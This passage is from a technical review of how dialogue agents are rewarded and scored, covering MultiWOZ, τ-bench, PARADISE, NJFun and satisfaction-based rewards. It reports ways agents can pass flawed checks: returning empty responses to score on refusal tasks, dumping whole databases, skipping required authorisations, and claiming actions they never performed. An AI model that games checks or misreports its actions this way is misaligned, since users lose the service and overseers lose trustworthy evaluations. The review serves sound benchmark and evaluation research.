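| True success | 60% | 73% | 92% |
| Measured success | 61% | 76% | 98% |
| Share of failures accepted | 10% | 18% | 78% |

The agent improves here, but the score increasingly overstates its success, and the check accepts most of the failures that remain. The calculation also assumes that the agent only changes how often it does things it already did. If it finds an easy way to pass without completing the task, true success can fall while the score rises. If the true success rate were 50% and the same check accepted half of all failures, it would report a success rate of 72.5%.

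A researcher who has measured a and w by hand can recover the true success rate as (measured − w)/(a − w). But both shares must be measured on the trained agent. Applying the original values to the last column gives an impossible true success rate of 104%.

### Inform, Success and BLEU

Researchers usually score agents on MultiWOZ by Inform, Success and BLEU (a measure of word overlap), the three parts of the Combined Score that Feng and colleagues used to rank conversations. In *Rewarding What Matters*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) define Inform as whether the agent understood the user's constraints and offered a suitable entity, such as a hotel. They define Success as whether its output included everything the user requested, such as a postcode. The Combined Score adds BLEU to the average of Inform and Success.

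The agents usually write placeholders instead of actual values, so a reply can earn credit for a phone number by including the phone number placeholder.

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) found that papers were inconsistent in how they prepared the MultiWOZ data and reported BLEU, Inform and Success scores. They re-evaluated 13 models as fairly as they could and concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable. They also released standard scoring scripts.

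Success scores still differed widely between papers. For UBAR, an agent from 2021, Du and colleagues list a Success rate of 71.0% on the first version of MultiWOZ. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists 82.8% on the same version. Cheng and colleagues re-implemented UBAR, while Du and colleagues used a model supplied by its developers, so some of the difference may come from the agent rather than the scoring. Still, the 11.8-point difference is larger than the whole gain from reinforcement learning in Du and colleagues' experiment. Rewards can therefore be compared only within one paper, using one set of scripts.

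### A reward built from the benchmark's metrics

Du and colleagues modelled their reward on the way MultiWOZ computes Inform and Success. As the agent generates each token, it receives credit for the constraints it has identified correctly and the requested facts it has included:

$$R = \frac{c_u\,e^{-\alpha m_u} + c_g\,e^{-\beta m_g}}{n_u + n_g} .$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of constraints in the turn, $c_u$ the number the agent has right so far and $m_u$ the share still missing. The symbols with g are the same quantities for requested facts, and α and β set how heavily missing items count. If the agent has all three constraints right and one of two requested facts, with β = 1, it earns (3 + 0.61)/5 = 0.72. Ordinary partial credit would give 0.8, so the exponential reduces the reward for a near miss but doesn't remove it.

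A version of the language model Flan-T5 was trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with either both parts of the reward or only one.

| Training | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.0 | 81.8 | 17.2 | 101.1 |
| Credit for constraints only | 92.1 | 87.5 | 15.6 | 105.4 |
| Credit for requested facts only | 91.2 | 87.0 | 16.1 | 105.2 |
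| Both | 96.1 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 111.5 |

The full reward raised Success by 10.6 points without lowering BLEU, so dense credit can improve the metrics it approximates. The experiment doesn't measure a training gap, because it includes no agent trained on Success alone.

It is also weak evidence that users would be better served. The formula, like Du and colleagues' definition of Success, penalises missing facts but not unnecessary ones, so an agent could earn full credit for requests by adding every possible fact to every reply. The steady BLEU score suggests that the agent didn't pad its replies this way on MultiWOZ. On a second dataset, conversations with an in-car assistant, the success measure also penalises unnecessary facts, and the agent scored 86.1 against 83.6 for the best earlier system.

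Six people also rated replies to 50 turns from the in-car dataset. They found the agent's replies more appropriate than those of two earlier systems and about as fluent as those of the better one. The raters judged single replies, not completed tasks, and they didn't compare the agent with its version before reinforcement learning.

### Higher success and worse sentences

Cheng and colleagues based the reward on success alone, giving 1 if the conversation achieved all the user's goals and 0 if it didn't. They started with MTTOD, an agent built on the small version of the language model T5, and a user simulator built on the same model. After both had learned by imitation, reinforcement learning updated the agent and the simulator in turn.

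Inform and Success don't measure how well an agent writes, so Cheng and colleagues added two scores. The sentence score is the average negative log-probability that a language model trained on MultiWOZ assigns to each token of a reply. Lower scores are better and mean more predictable wording. The session score is a classifier's average confidence that neighbouring turns belong together, with a maximum of 100.

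They also tried adding each quality score to the reward, as 0.1 divided by the sentence score or 0.1 times the session score. The table shows the average of the five runs they published for each reward.

| Training reward | Inform | Success | Sentence score | Session score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 94.0 | 91.0 | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Success | 98.0 | 97.1 | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Success and sentence score | 93.5 | 90.8 | 0.83 | 93.9 |
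| Success and session score | 93.0 | 88.8 | 0.85 | 93.5 |

Training on success raised the Success score by 6.1 points but made both quality scores worse. One reply from the trained agent reads "Cote is cb21uf", where Cote is a restaurant and cb21uf is its postcode. The user had asked for the postcode, so the check correctly accepted the reply, and the reward did not penalize its awkward wording.

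The quality scores are weaker evidence than this example. Human-written replies in the MultiWOZ test set scored 1.44 for sentences and 93.1 for sessions, worse than the trained agent on both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that patterns common in the training data score better, so unusual but good writing also scores badly. The run with the highest Success, 98.5%, kept the original sentence score of 0.79, so the damage wasn't inevitable.

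Adding quality to the reward mostly made training less reliable. The main results show only two of the five runs, and in those two, both quality scores were higher than after training with success alone. Over all five runs, the session score did not improve when it was part of the reward, and Success fell below its level before reinforcement learning. With the sentence score in the reward, Success ranged from 79.6% to 96.9%, compared with 95.7% to 98.5% for success alone.

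The sentence bonus may have lowered success by rewarding failed conversations. With the bonus, a failed conversation earns about 0.12 instead of 0, and the published update formula does not subtract expected reward, so training makes failed conversations more likely as well as successful ones. The agent is unlikely to have learned to trade success for better sentences, because improving the sentence score from 0.87 to 0.79 adds only 0.012 to the reward, the same as raising the success rate by 1.2 percentage points.

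Some of the gain in Success may also come from the simulator. Cheng and colleagues tested the trained agent only with the simulator that had trained alongside it. In the 2022 experiment with paired GPT-2 models, most of the gain disappeared when the original simulator was put back.

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) had already identified a likely cause of the damage to the language. Cheng and colleagues treated every token as an action, so the reward for a whole conversation changed the probability of each word. The earlier paper argues that this word-level training has major limitations for learning dialogue strategies. It proposes that the model first learn a set of hidden actions from human conversations, each representing roughly what to say rather than the exact wording. Reinforcement learning then chooses among those actions instead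 of among words. This was significantly more effective than word-level training and did not produce incomprehensible language. The method does not correct errors in the success label, however, because an agent can write fluent English and still choose the wrong thing to say.

### Failures that the database check accepts

Agents that use tools can write fluent replies and still get the task wrong, so *τ-bench* compares the final database with a stored goal state and checks the agent's messages for any required facts. It also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k attempts, because a customer-service agent that succeeds only sometimes is of limited use.

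The comparison fails when the correct result is an unchanged database. Some *τ-bench* customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them, so it scored 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

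The audit also found a smaller flaw in the search for required facts. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, and the check only tests whether the agent's messages contain that text. An agent that sends the customer the entire database therefore passes the check.

Zhu and colleagues say these flaws overestimate performance by 38% and 40%, but those figures apply to agents that exploit the flaws. A competent agent passes the same tasks legitimately when it looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains the refusal, so subtracting 38 points from its score would be wrong. The flaw inflates that agent's score only on tasks where the agent left the database unchanged for a bad reason, such as misunderstanding the request.

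The flaw is more serious when the check is used as a reward. On a task with a forbidden request, a careful refusal, an invented excuse and silence all earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor the careful refusal. Across the airline set, an agent that would pass fewer than 38% of tasks by trying can earn more by doing nothing. A large turn penalty creates the same incentive to give up, but here the incentive comes from the success label.

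### Passes that broke the rules

An agent can also reach the right final state improperly, for instance by skipping a required authorisation or telling the customer something false on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three language models on the airline and retail tasks, with four attempts per task, and had GPT-5 judge the complete transcripts. A pass survived their stricter test only if the agent:

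- followed the company's policy,
- described that policy correctly,
- reported data accurately,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- respected the user's stated preferences, and
- answered the user's direct questions or explained why it hadn't.

The last column below isn't in the paper. It gives w, the share of real failures that *τ-bench* accepted, assuming the stricter test is correct.

| Model and tasks | *τ-bench* success | Success without violations | Share of passes with a violation | Share of failures accepted |
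|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 47% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 34% |

The stricter test can only turn passes into failures, so the label disagreement equals the difference between the first two rates, which ranges from 16 to 52 points. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail on the ordinary score but loses to it on the stricter one. The two scores are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, meaning that a change that raises the *τ-bench* score can lower the rate of rule-abiding success. Reliability also fell. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks by the ordinary score but on only 24% by the stricter one.

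Whether these passes should count as failures depends on how success is defined. Cao and colleagues treat every violation as equally disqualifying and acknowledge that this ignores severity. If the agent misstated a rule but changed the order correctly, the customer still got what they needed. But GPT-5 also repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call. The customer wrongly expects the action to happen, and the database comparison does not detect the failure if the stored goal state didn't include that action.

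The violations the judge reported are reasonably well supported. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline passes and confirmed the judge's finding in 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. They did not read the unflagged passes in the same way, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which is a reason for caution about its lead over the other two models.

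*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found far fewer violations when it checked 1,368 retail conversations from τ²-bench against two general rules that the scoring doesn't check explicitly. In three conversations, the agent changed an order's items and then, in a later turn, its address, although the policy requires changing the address first. All three received full reward because the final database was correct. They make up 0.2% of the conversations, whereas Cao and colleagues flagged 27% to 78% of passes, so the estimated error depends heavily on which rules an audit covers.

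Some reported violations may not be violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a τ²-bench conversation that earned the full reward of 1.0 but only 85 out of 100 from AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's procedure. The agent had cancelled a reservation without retrieving it again to confirm the change. Confirming is sensible because a tool call can fail silently, but the requirement to do so came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted. It is debatable whether an agent should fail for departing from that plan.

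Even a rare violation matters in training if it makes the check easier to pass. The agents in the previous section that were trained on *τ-bench* tasks learned from some form of this final-state check. An outcome reward gives an agent no reason to ask for confirmation if skipping it produces the same final database in fewer steps.

### Successes that the checks reject

Wrongly rejected successes have received less attention, partly because auditors tend to read passes. Both benchmarks produce them.

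The usual evaluation on MultiWOZ takes the user's lines from a recorded conversation, regardless of what the agent says. Cheng and colleagues give an example with a user who likes Indian food. The recorded agent asks about price, but the new agent asks about area, which is an equally good question. The recorded user still replies "Expensive would be great", and the rest of the conversation no longer fits. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the recorded lines with a simulator that responds to the agent, Success rose for all three agents they tested.

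| Agent | Success with recorded user | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |

They attribute the increase to removing mismatched lines. Some of it may instead come from their simulator, which tracks unfinished goals and pursues them, and so could be easier to serve than the recorded users. The best agent also changed, from MTTOD to UBAR.

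BLEU penalises valid alternative replies even more. MTTOD's replies averaged 19.47 BLEU, but 4,686 of the 7,372 scored below 1. Adding BLEU to a reward or ranking therefore marks down many replies because they differ from a single recorded wording.

*τ-bench* can reject an acceptable solution when a customer's request has more than one but the stored goal state includes only one. Cao and colleagues found tasks that omit legitimate alternatives, although Zhu and colleagues had earlier credited the benchmark with goal states that cover every successful outcome. In some conversations, a written criterion correctly accepted the alternative while the database comparison rejected it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a fixed final-state check can differ from human judgments of alternative solutions.

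Neither paper gives a rate for wrongly rejected successes. Cao and colleagues found few flaws of this kind in the benchmark, but their complete manual review covered only flagged passes, so it can't show how many failures were really successes. In the airline results, GPT-5 passed about 120 of 200 conversations, and 32 of those passes had a violation. Its true success rate would be 60% only if 32 of its roughly 80 failures were valid solutions, which seems unlikely, though no one has checked.

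Errors by the simulated user can also cause wrong rejections, because the score counts the resulting failures against the agent. τ²-bench reports simulator errors in 40% of the original retail conversations and critical errors in 12%.

Training an agent on a check that rejects some valid solutions can raise its score without helping more customers. Suppose the agent really succeeds 60% of the time and the check accepts 90% of those successes, so measured success is 54%. If the agent learns to use only the solutions the annotators stored, measured success rises to 60% while real success stays the same. The agent has also lost some valid ways of helping customers.

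### What later benchmarks fixed

The telecom tasks added in τ²-bench remove the reward for doing nothing. Each task consists of a fault, such as a phone in airplane mode, the actions that repair it, and conditions that hold once it is repaired. A program confirms that the conditions hold after the last repair but not before it, so an agent that returns empty responses can't pass by itself. Any sequence of actions that solves the problem passes. The simulated users are also more reliable, with errors in 16% of conversations and critical errors in 6%.

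The tradeoff is that these tasks can miss unwanted changes that a comparison of the whole database would catch. A condition such as "the service is connected" ignores changes elsewhere, so an agent that restored the connection but also altered the customer's plan might pass.

The airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench kept the original check of the database and communicated facts. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, airline scores depend only on those two. An agent that does nothing will therefore still pass any airline task that requires an unchanged database and no particular message.

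*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Reviewers check each task individually to confirm that the rules don't support conflicting outcomes and that the scoring rejects agents that do nothing, miss required changes, or make wrong or extra ones. These checks address wrongly accepted failures more directly than wrongly rejected successes, since a task may still have valid solutions that no reviewer thought of.

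Researchers still use the older tasks. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested three recent models on 50 *τ-bench* airline tasks, scoring each attempt by checking the final state. With an ordinary simulated user, GPT-5.4 nano passed 9.6% of attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash 38.0% and Kimi K2.6 40.8%. If those tasks match the ones Zhu and colleagues examined, an agent that did nothing would have scored the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

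## Trials with people

The experiments so far relied almost entirely on programs to determine whether a dialogue succeeded. Researchers can also test an agent with people, counting how many tasks they complete and asking what they thought of it. Success measured from the log often differs from the user's own judgment, and researchers have trained agents on both.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and cost

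In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a single score for a conversation that predicts how satisfied the user will be. It adds up task success and subtracts the costs of getting there:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i).$$

Here κ measures task success, and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repair utterances, which correct a misunderstanding. The weights α and $w_i$ set how much each factor counts. $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a factor's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that seconds and utterances are on the same scale.

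To calculate κ, an evaluator compares the values that agent and user exchanged with those on the task sheet:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where P(A) is the share of values that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because κ counts single values, it also gives partial credit.

The weights come from a survey in which people carry out assigned tasks with different agents and rate their satisfaction. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings. Factors without a significant effect drop out, and a second regression on the rest gives the final weights. The formula can then predict satisfaction without further surveys, so it is tempting to use it as a training reward.

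Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for two train-timetable agents, each with eight users. Agent A checks what it heard with yes-or-no questions. Agent B builds its guess into the next question, for example by asking when the user wants to leave Merano, and relies on the user to object. A gets every value right for six users and B for four. But A needs 27 repair utterances per conversation and B only 10, and on ratings that run from 1 to 6, users give A an average of 2 and B an average of 3.5. The total number of utterances drops out of the regression because it rises and falls with repairs, which leaves

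$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repair utterances}).$$

Agent B scores 0.44 and agent A −0.44, although the difference isn't quite statistically significant. An oracle reward would rank A higher, since A completes 75% of its tasks and B completes 50%. The formula is the right choice if the designer wants satisfied callers, but the oracle is better if the aim is for callers to catch the right train.

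With the normalisation undone, raising κ from 0 to 1 is worth about 18 repair utterances. This is close to the 20 turn penalties that a success is worth under the common reward of 20 points minus the number of turns. In three of the invented conversations, an uncorrected error left κ at 0.46, a loss equal to about ten repair utterances. In one of the sample dialogues, agent A uses ten repair utterances to deal with a misheard city. An agent trained on this formula would have almost no incentive to correct such an error.

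Using the formula as a reward has several problems. To calculate κ, the developer has to know what the user wanted, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, adds that real users usually can't be made to fill in a questionnaire, and that it is unclear how to turn a questionnaire into one number. Walker and colleagues warn against applying one agent's weights to other agents or tasks. They also concede that κ treats all correct solutions alike, so an agent that suggests a local train scores as well as one that finds the express.

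Training makes the problem with the weights worse, because they reflect what correlated with satisfaction in conversations with the original agents, but the trained agent will behave differently. For example, repairs predict dissatisfaction largely because they follow misunderstandings. An agent can avoid repairs by understanding better, but also by never revealing what it heard. The normalisation also needs care, because if a developer recalculated the averages on each new batch of training conversations, the average performance of every batch would be zero, however good the agent became.

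### Training on callers' conversations

Two of PARADISE's developers also worked on NJFun, an experimental telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes the trial, which was first published in 2002. In a typical call, someone asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The agent confirms the town and the time of day with the caller, but not the activity, and then names a winery.

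NJFun needed an activity, a location and a time of day. Singh and colleagues fixed the obvious decisions by hand and left the agent two kinds of choice: whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm a value or move on. These choices arose in 42 situations with two options each, so there were 2⁴² possible policies.

The trial used no simulator. During training, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project held 311 conversations with an agent that chose at random between the two options. From these conversations, the researchers estimated how often each action a in state s led to each next state s′, written P(s′|s, a), and then solved

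$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

for the expected total reward Q of every action, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. It opens with an open question, narrows the question if it has to ask again, and mostly confirms values that the speech recogniser was unsure of.

The reward was 1 if the agent searched the database for exactly the three values on the task sheet and −1 otherwise, with no turn penalty. Apart from its scale, this is an oracle reward for strict task completion. Another 21 employees then tested the learned policy in 124 conversations. Strict completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059). If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

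After each call, people rated the conversation and filled in a short survey. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each change, calculated from the change and its p-value.

| Measure (range) | Training | Test | p | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict completion (−1 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.059 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 | 0.05 to 0.87 |
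| Bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 | −0.24 to 0.10 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 | Too small a change to tell |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| NJFun understood (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 | −0.26 to 0.46 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 | −0.65 to 0.35 |

None of the users' ratings changed significantly. Singh and colleagues did notice that extreme ratings, both good and bad, became rarer under the learned policy, but they had no firm explanation.

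The measure in the second row, which is directly relevant to designed rewards, counts the correct values if none is wrong and gives −1 if any is wrong. Singh and colleagues also computed the policy that would maximise this measure, and found only very minor differences from the policy trained on strict completion. They didn't test this policy on people, but its training gap would presumably have been close to zero. Giving partial credit for an incomplete search was fairly safe here because a single wrong value cancelled all the credit.

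### What the flat ratings can show

The trial was too small to rule out that completing more tasks helped users. Suppose that completing a task raises people's rating of their willingness to use NJFun by a whole point. Completion rose by 11 percentage points, so the average rating should rise by only 0.11. The interval for the change in that rating runs from −0.65 to 0.35, which includes both 0.11 and 0. The researchers would have needed nearly 3,000 subjects, instead of 75, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

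If the 11-point gain is accurate, the ratings imply that completing a task raised willingness to use the service by at most about three points on the five-point scale. This is a loose limit, and the data are compatible with a moderate benefit to users, no benefit or a small loss.

The benefit might also really have been small. If NJFun failed to catch the town, it searched the whole state and read out a longer list, which may still have included the right place. The strict measure counts this as a failure. The survey asked users whether they had completed the task and got the information they needed. Their answers would have shown how often they disagreed with the log, but Singh and colleagues leave the answers out of their table of results.

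The gain in completion is uncertain and was uneven across tasks. Completion rose from 46% to 69% over the last four of the six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% over the first two, though that drop wasn't significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits experienced callers. Another possible reason is that the test group's agent behaved the same way on every call, so people could get used to it, whereas the training group's agent kept changing. In that case, part of the improvement comes from the agent's consistency rather than better choices.

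NJFun's learned policy beat random choices, but the trial gives little reason to think it beat one a sensible designer would write. Because the training choices were random, a few training conversations happened to follow any given policy from start to finish. The 12 that matched the learned policy had a success rate of 83%, but new callers using that policy succeeded only 64% of the time. A drop is expected because the method picked the policy that looked best on those same training conversations. The best of the standard hand-written policies, which always asks open questions and always confirms, succeeded in about 64% of its 11 matching training conversations.

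### When the log and the user disagree

NJFun's users forgot or misread their tasks at an unknown rate. Later trials in Cambridge quantified the problem. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* gives the example of a conversation about an English restaurant. The user called it a success, but it was scored as a failure from the log because he never asked for the address, which his task sheet listed.

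The reward is 20 points for success minus 1 for each exchange, so this three-exchange conversation earns 17 points when the user judges success and −3 when success is judged from the log. The agent answered every question correctly, and it could have passed the log-based check only by volunteering the address. If many users forget requests, training on the log-based check therefore rewards an agent for giving facts that nobody asked for.

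Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning from Real Users* that, in their experience, paid users depart from the assigned goal in this way at least 20% of the time. These users don't need the information, so they have little reason to follow the goal exactly. Asking users whether a dialogue succeeded is also unreliable, because paid participants sometimes answer carelessly and real customers often won't answer at all.

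The Cambridge group had earlier solved this by training only on conversations where the user's label matched the log's, and discarding the rest. Su and colleagues needed about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones, so the labels disagreed in about 41% of them. The later trial needed about 700 to get the same number, a disagreement rate of about 29%. Both trials used the same restaurant service, and both figures include early conversations with agents that had barely begun to learn, so a fully trained agent might produce fewer disagreements.

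The filter also removes conversations in which the user was satisfied but had forgotten a request, and these may be good examples of how to serve someone.

### Estimating success without knowing the goal

Su and colleagues wanted a reward that didn't require the task sheet or the user's opinion. They trained a neural network to rate finished conversations. Its input for each exchange was 617 numbers encoding the user's latest action, the agent's belief state, the agent's reply and the turn number. They generated the training conversations with a simulator and labelled each one with the objective verdict.

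The argument for using labels from a simulator to judge conversations with real users is that a simulated user never forgets a request. In a simulated conversation, a system that does everything the user asked for has therefore also done everything on the task sheet. A network trained on these labels should learn to recognise whether the system did everything the user asked for. It should label the conversation about the English restaurant a success, because the user asked for one fact and received it.

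With 18,000 training conversations, every version of the network correctly classified more than 93% of simulated test conversations. The researchers then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained two kinds of agent, one on the network's classifications and one on the conversations where the user's report matched the log. They trained three agents of each kind on 500 usable conversations, then turned learning off and collected 100 more conversations with each agent. Users reported success in 89.5% of conversations with the network-trained agents and 84.9% with the others. They also rated the network-trained agents slightly higher for quality, at 3.94 against 3.77 on a scale from 0 to 5.

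Both differences are about one and a half standard errors, so they don't establish that the network was a better reward. Su and colleagues reasonably claim only that it did at least as well, and it reached that level with 350 fewer conversations. The method still depends on a simulator. If real users phrase requests or change their minds in ways the simulated ones never do, the network has no examples to learn from.

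*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* removes that dependence by learning from users' ratings during training. A network trained on 8,565 earlier conversations without success labels compresses each conversation into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that judges a new case by its similarity to earlier ones, then estimates the probability that the user would call the conversation a success. If the estimate falls between 15% and 85%, the system asks the user. Otherwise it uses its own prediction as the reward. The model also assumes that some answers are wrong, so a single careless rating has little effect.

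The trial compared four sources for judging whether a dialogue had succeeded, with three agents for each. The agents were otherwise identical, and the reward was always 20 for success, minus one for each turn. The table gives the share of users who said yes when asked whether they had found all the information they were looking for, with one standard error.

| Source of the verdict in training | Conversations 400–500 | Conversations 500–850 | Questions to users |
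|---|---|---|---|
| Only where user and log agreed | 85.0 ± 2.1% | – | After every conversation |
| Network trained on simulations | 89.0 ± 1.8% | – | None |
| User's answer | 90.7 ± 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0% | After every conversation |
| Estimate, with questions when unsure | 91.7 ± 1.6% | 90.9 ± 0.9% | About 150 per agent |

The agents trained on the estimate finished 3.8 points ahead of those in the third row, even though the third row's success verdict is the user's own answer, which is also the evaluation here. For the success verdict, the training gap is therefore negative. This is probably because the estimate averages out careless answers, which make the raw answers a noisy reward. The evidence for the lead is moderately good. The difference is statistically significant if every conversation counts as independent, but there were only three agents per row, and most of the lead appeared because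 the third row's agents did worse in the second period than in the first.

The filtered agents did worst, although they trained only on conversations whose outcomes two sources had confirmed. The paper suggests that users often report success where the log records failure, so the filter discards conversations that are useful successes by the users' answers.

The estimator was markedly weak at recognising failures. Over the whole of training, it relied on its own prediction for 2,096 conversations, 204 of which users called failures. It recognised only 52% of these failures and accepted the rest as successes, along with practically all the real successes. Its measured success rate would therefore be about 95% where users reported 90%. The errors did no visible harm here because the agents rarely failed. For a weaker agent, or one trained for much longer, a reward that treats about half of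 all failures as successes would be a serious flaw.

### Satisfaction as the reward

All of these estimators are meant to detect whether the user got the information. Ultes argues for rewarding user satisfaction directly. In his view, researchers adopted task success only because it correlates with satisfaction, and satisfaction better predicts whether someone will use the system again. Satisfaction is also easier to carry over to new tasks, because signs of a bad conversation, such as repeated questions, look much the same whether the subject is buses or hotels.

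Users' own ratings vary a lot, so he uses interaction quality, a grade that experts give to recorded conversations, from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). The recordings are calls from people in Pittsburgh to a bus information service called Let's Go. These callers had real journeys to make, unlike the participants in the other trials, who were all acting out tasks. Three experts graded each of 4,885 turns in 200 calls, and the median of their grades became that turn's label.

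For a conversation of T turns with a final grade of iq, the reward is

$$R_{IQ} = -T + 5\,(iq - 1).$$

The top grade earns 20 points and the lowest earns 0, the same range as in the usual success reward, so one grade higher makes up for five more exchanges. During training, a neural network predicts the grade from signs such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the agent had to repeat its question.

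Ultes's best network predicted the grade correctly 54% of the time, averaged across the five grades, compared with 69% for human annotators. It was within one grade 94% of the time. An earlier test method allowed turns from the same call into both the training and the test data, which inflated such networks' scores to as high as 78% because they recognised calls they had already seen.

Ultes then used the predicted grades as the reward to train agents with simulated users in five other domains, including hotels and laptops. These agents had similar success rates to agents trained on task success, achieved higher estimated satisfaction, and coped better with recognition errors. The success rates are encouraging because the reward contained no information about the task. The higher satisfaction is less informative because no person rated these agents, and the satisfaction scores came from the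 same kind of network that supplied the reward.

In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) tried the same reward with a network that reads the text of the conversation, the only input available to a chatbot without speech recognition. The network learned from 400 graded Let's Go calls. She trained each agent on 1,000 conversations with simulated users and averaged three runs.

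| Task | Success, trained on task success | Success, trained on predicted grade |
|---|---|---|
| Buses, 4 constraints | 99% | 99% |
| Buses, 6 constraints | 81% | 97% |
| Cambridge restaurants, 3 constraints | 99% | 44% |

On the harder bus task, the satisfaction reward beat the success reward by 16 points and shortened conversations from 11 turns to 8.9. This may be because satisfaction scores still distinguish better conversations from worse ones when all of them fail. But the same network did badly as a reward for restaurants, lowering performance by 55 points, and the three runs there had a spread of about 26 points. Rojas-Barahona attributes the failure to the network's reliance on wording learned from bus calls. Signs such as repeated questions carry over better.

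Even with a good predictor of interaction quality, a failed call can earn a higher reward than a successful one. If the speech recogniser misrecognises a bus stop with high confidence, the agent may promptly give the timetable for the wrong street. The call is short and has no repeated questions, so Ultes's network may predict a high grade. A grade of 5 after five turns gives a reward of 15. A call that needs nine turns and some repetition to find the right bus might get a grade of 3 and a reward of 1. The caller will discover the error later, at the bus stop, but neither the reward nor the training will take it into account.

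### People in place of simulators on τ-bench

Newer agents are much more capable than the telephone services, and language models can also play the customer and fill in the satisfaction survey. Zhou and colleagues tested how well these models stand in for people in both roles. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from *τ-bench*. Three people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and they used the benchmark's usual comparison of the final database to determine whether it passed. They then ran the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer.

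The agent passed 63.6% of its conversations with people. It passed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its pass rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role.

The customers simulated by GPT-4o were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than the human participants. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite expression, compared with 15%. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after the agent failed to find the account, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote complete sentences and finished the same task in three turns. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in an airline task, the person repeated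 that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested carrying on with something else.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that simulators give agents an "easy mode" is plausible, but by one of their measures, a simulator can sound unlike people and still give roughly the right pass rate, or the reverse. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated how far each simulator's pass rates differed from people's, on average over the levels. GPT-4o's style was among the least human of the general-purpose models, but its pass rates differed by 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points by which groups of people differed from each other. GPT-5.1 sounded more like a person, but its pass rates differed by 17.2 points.

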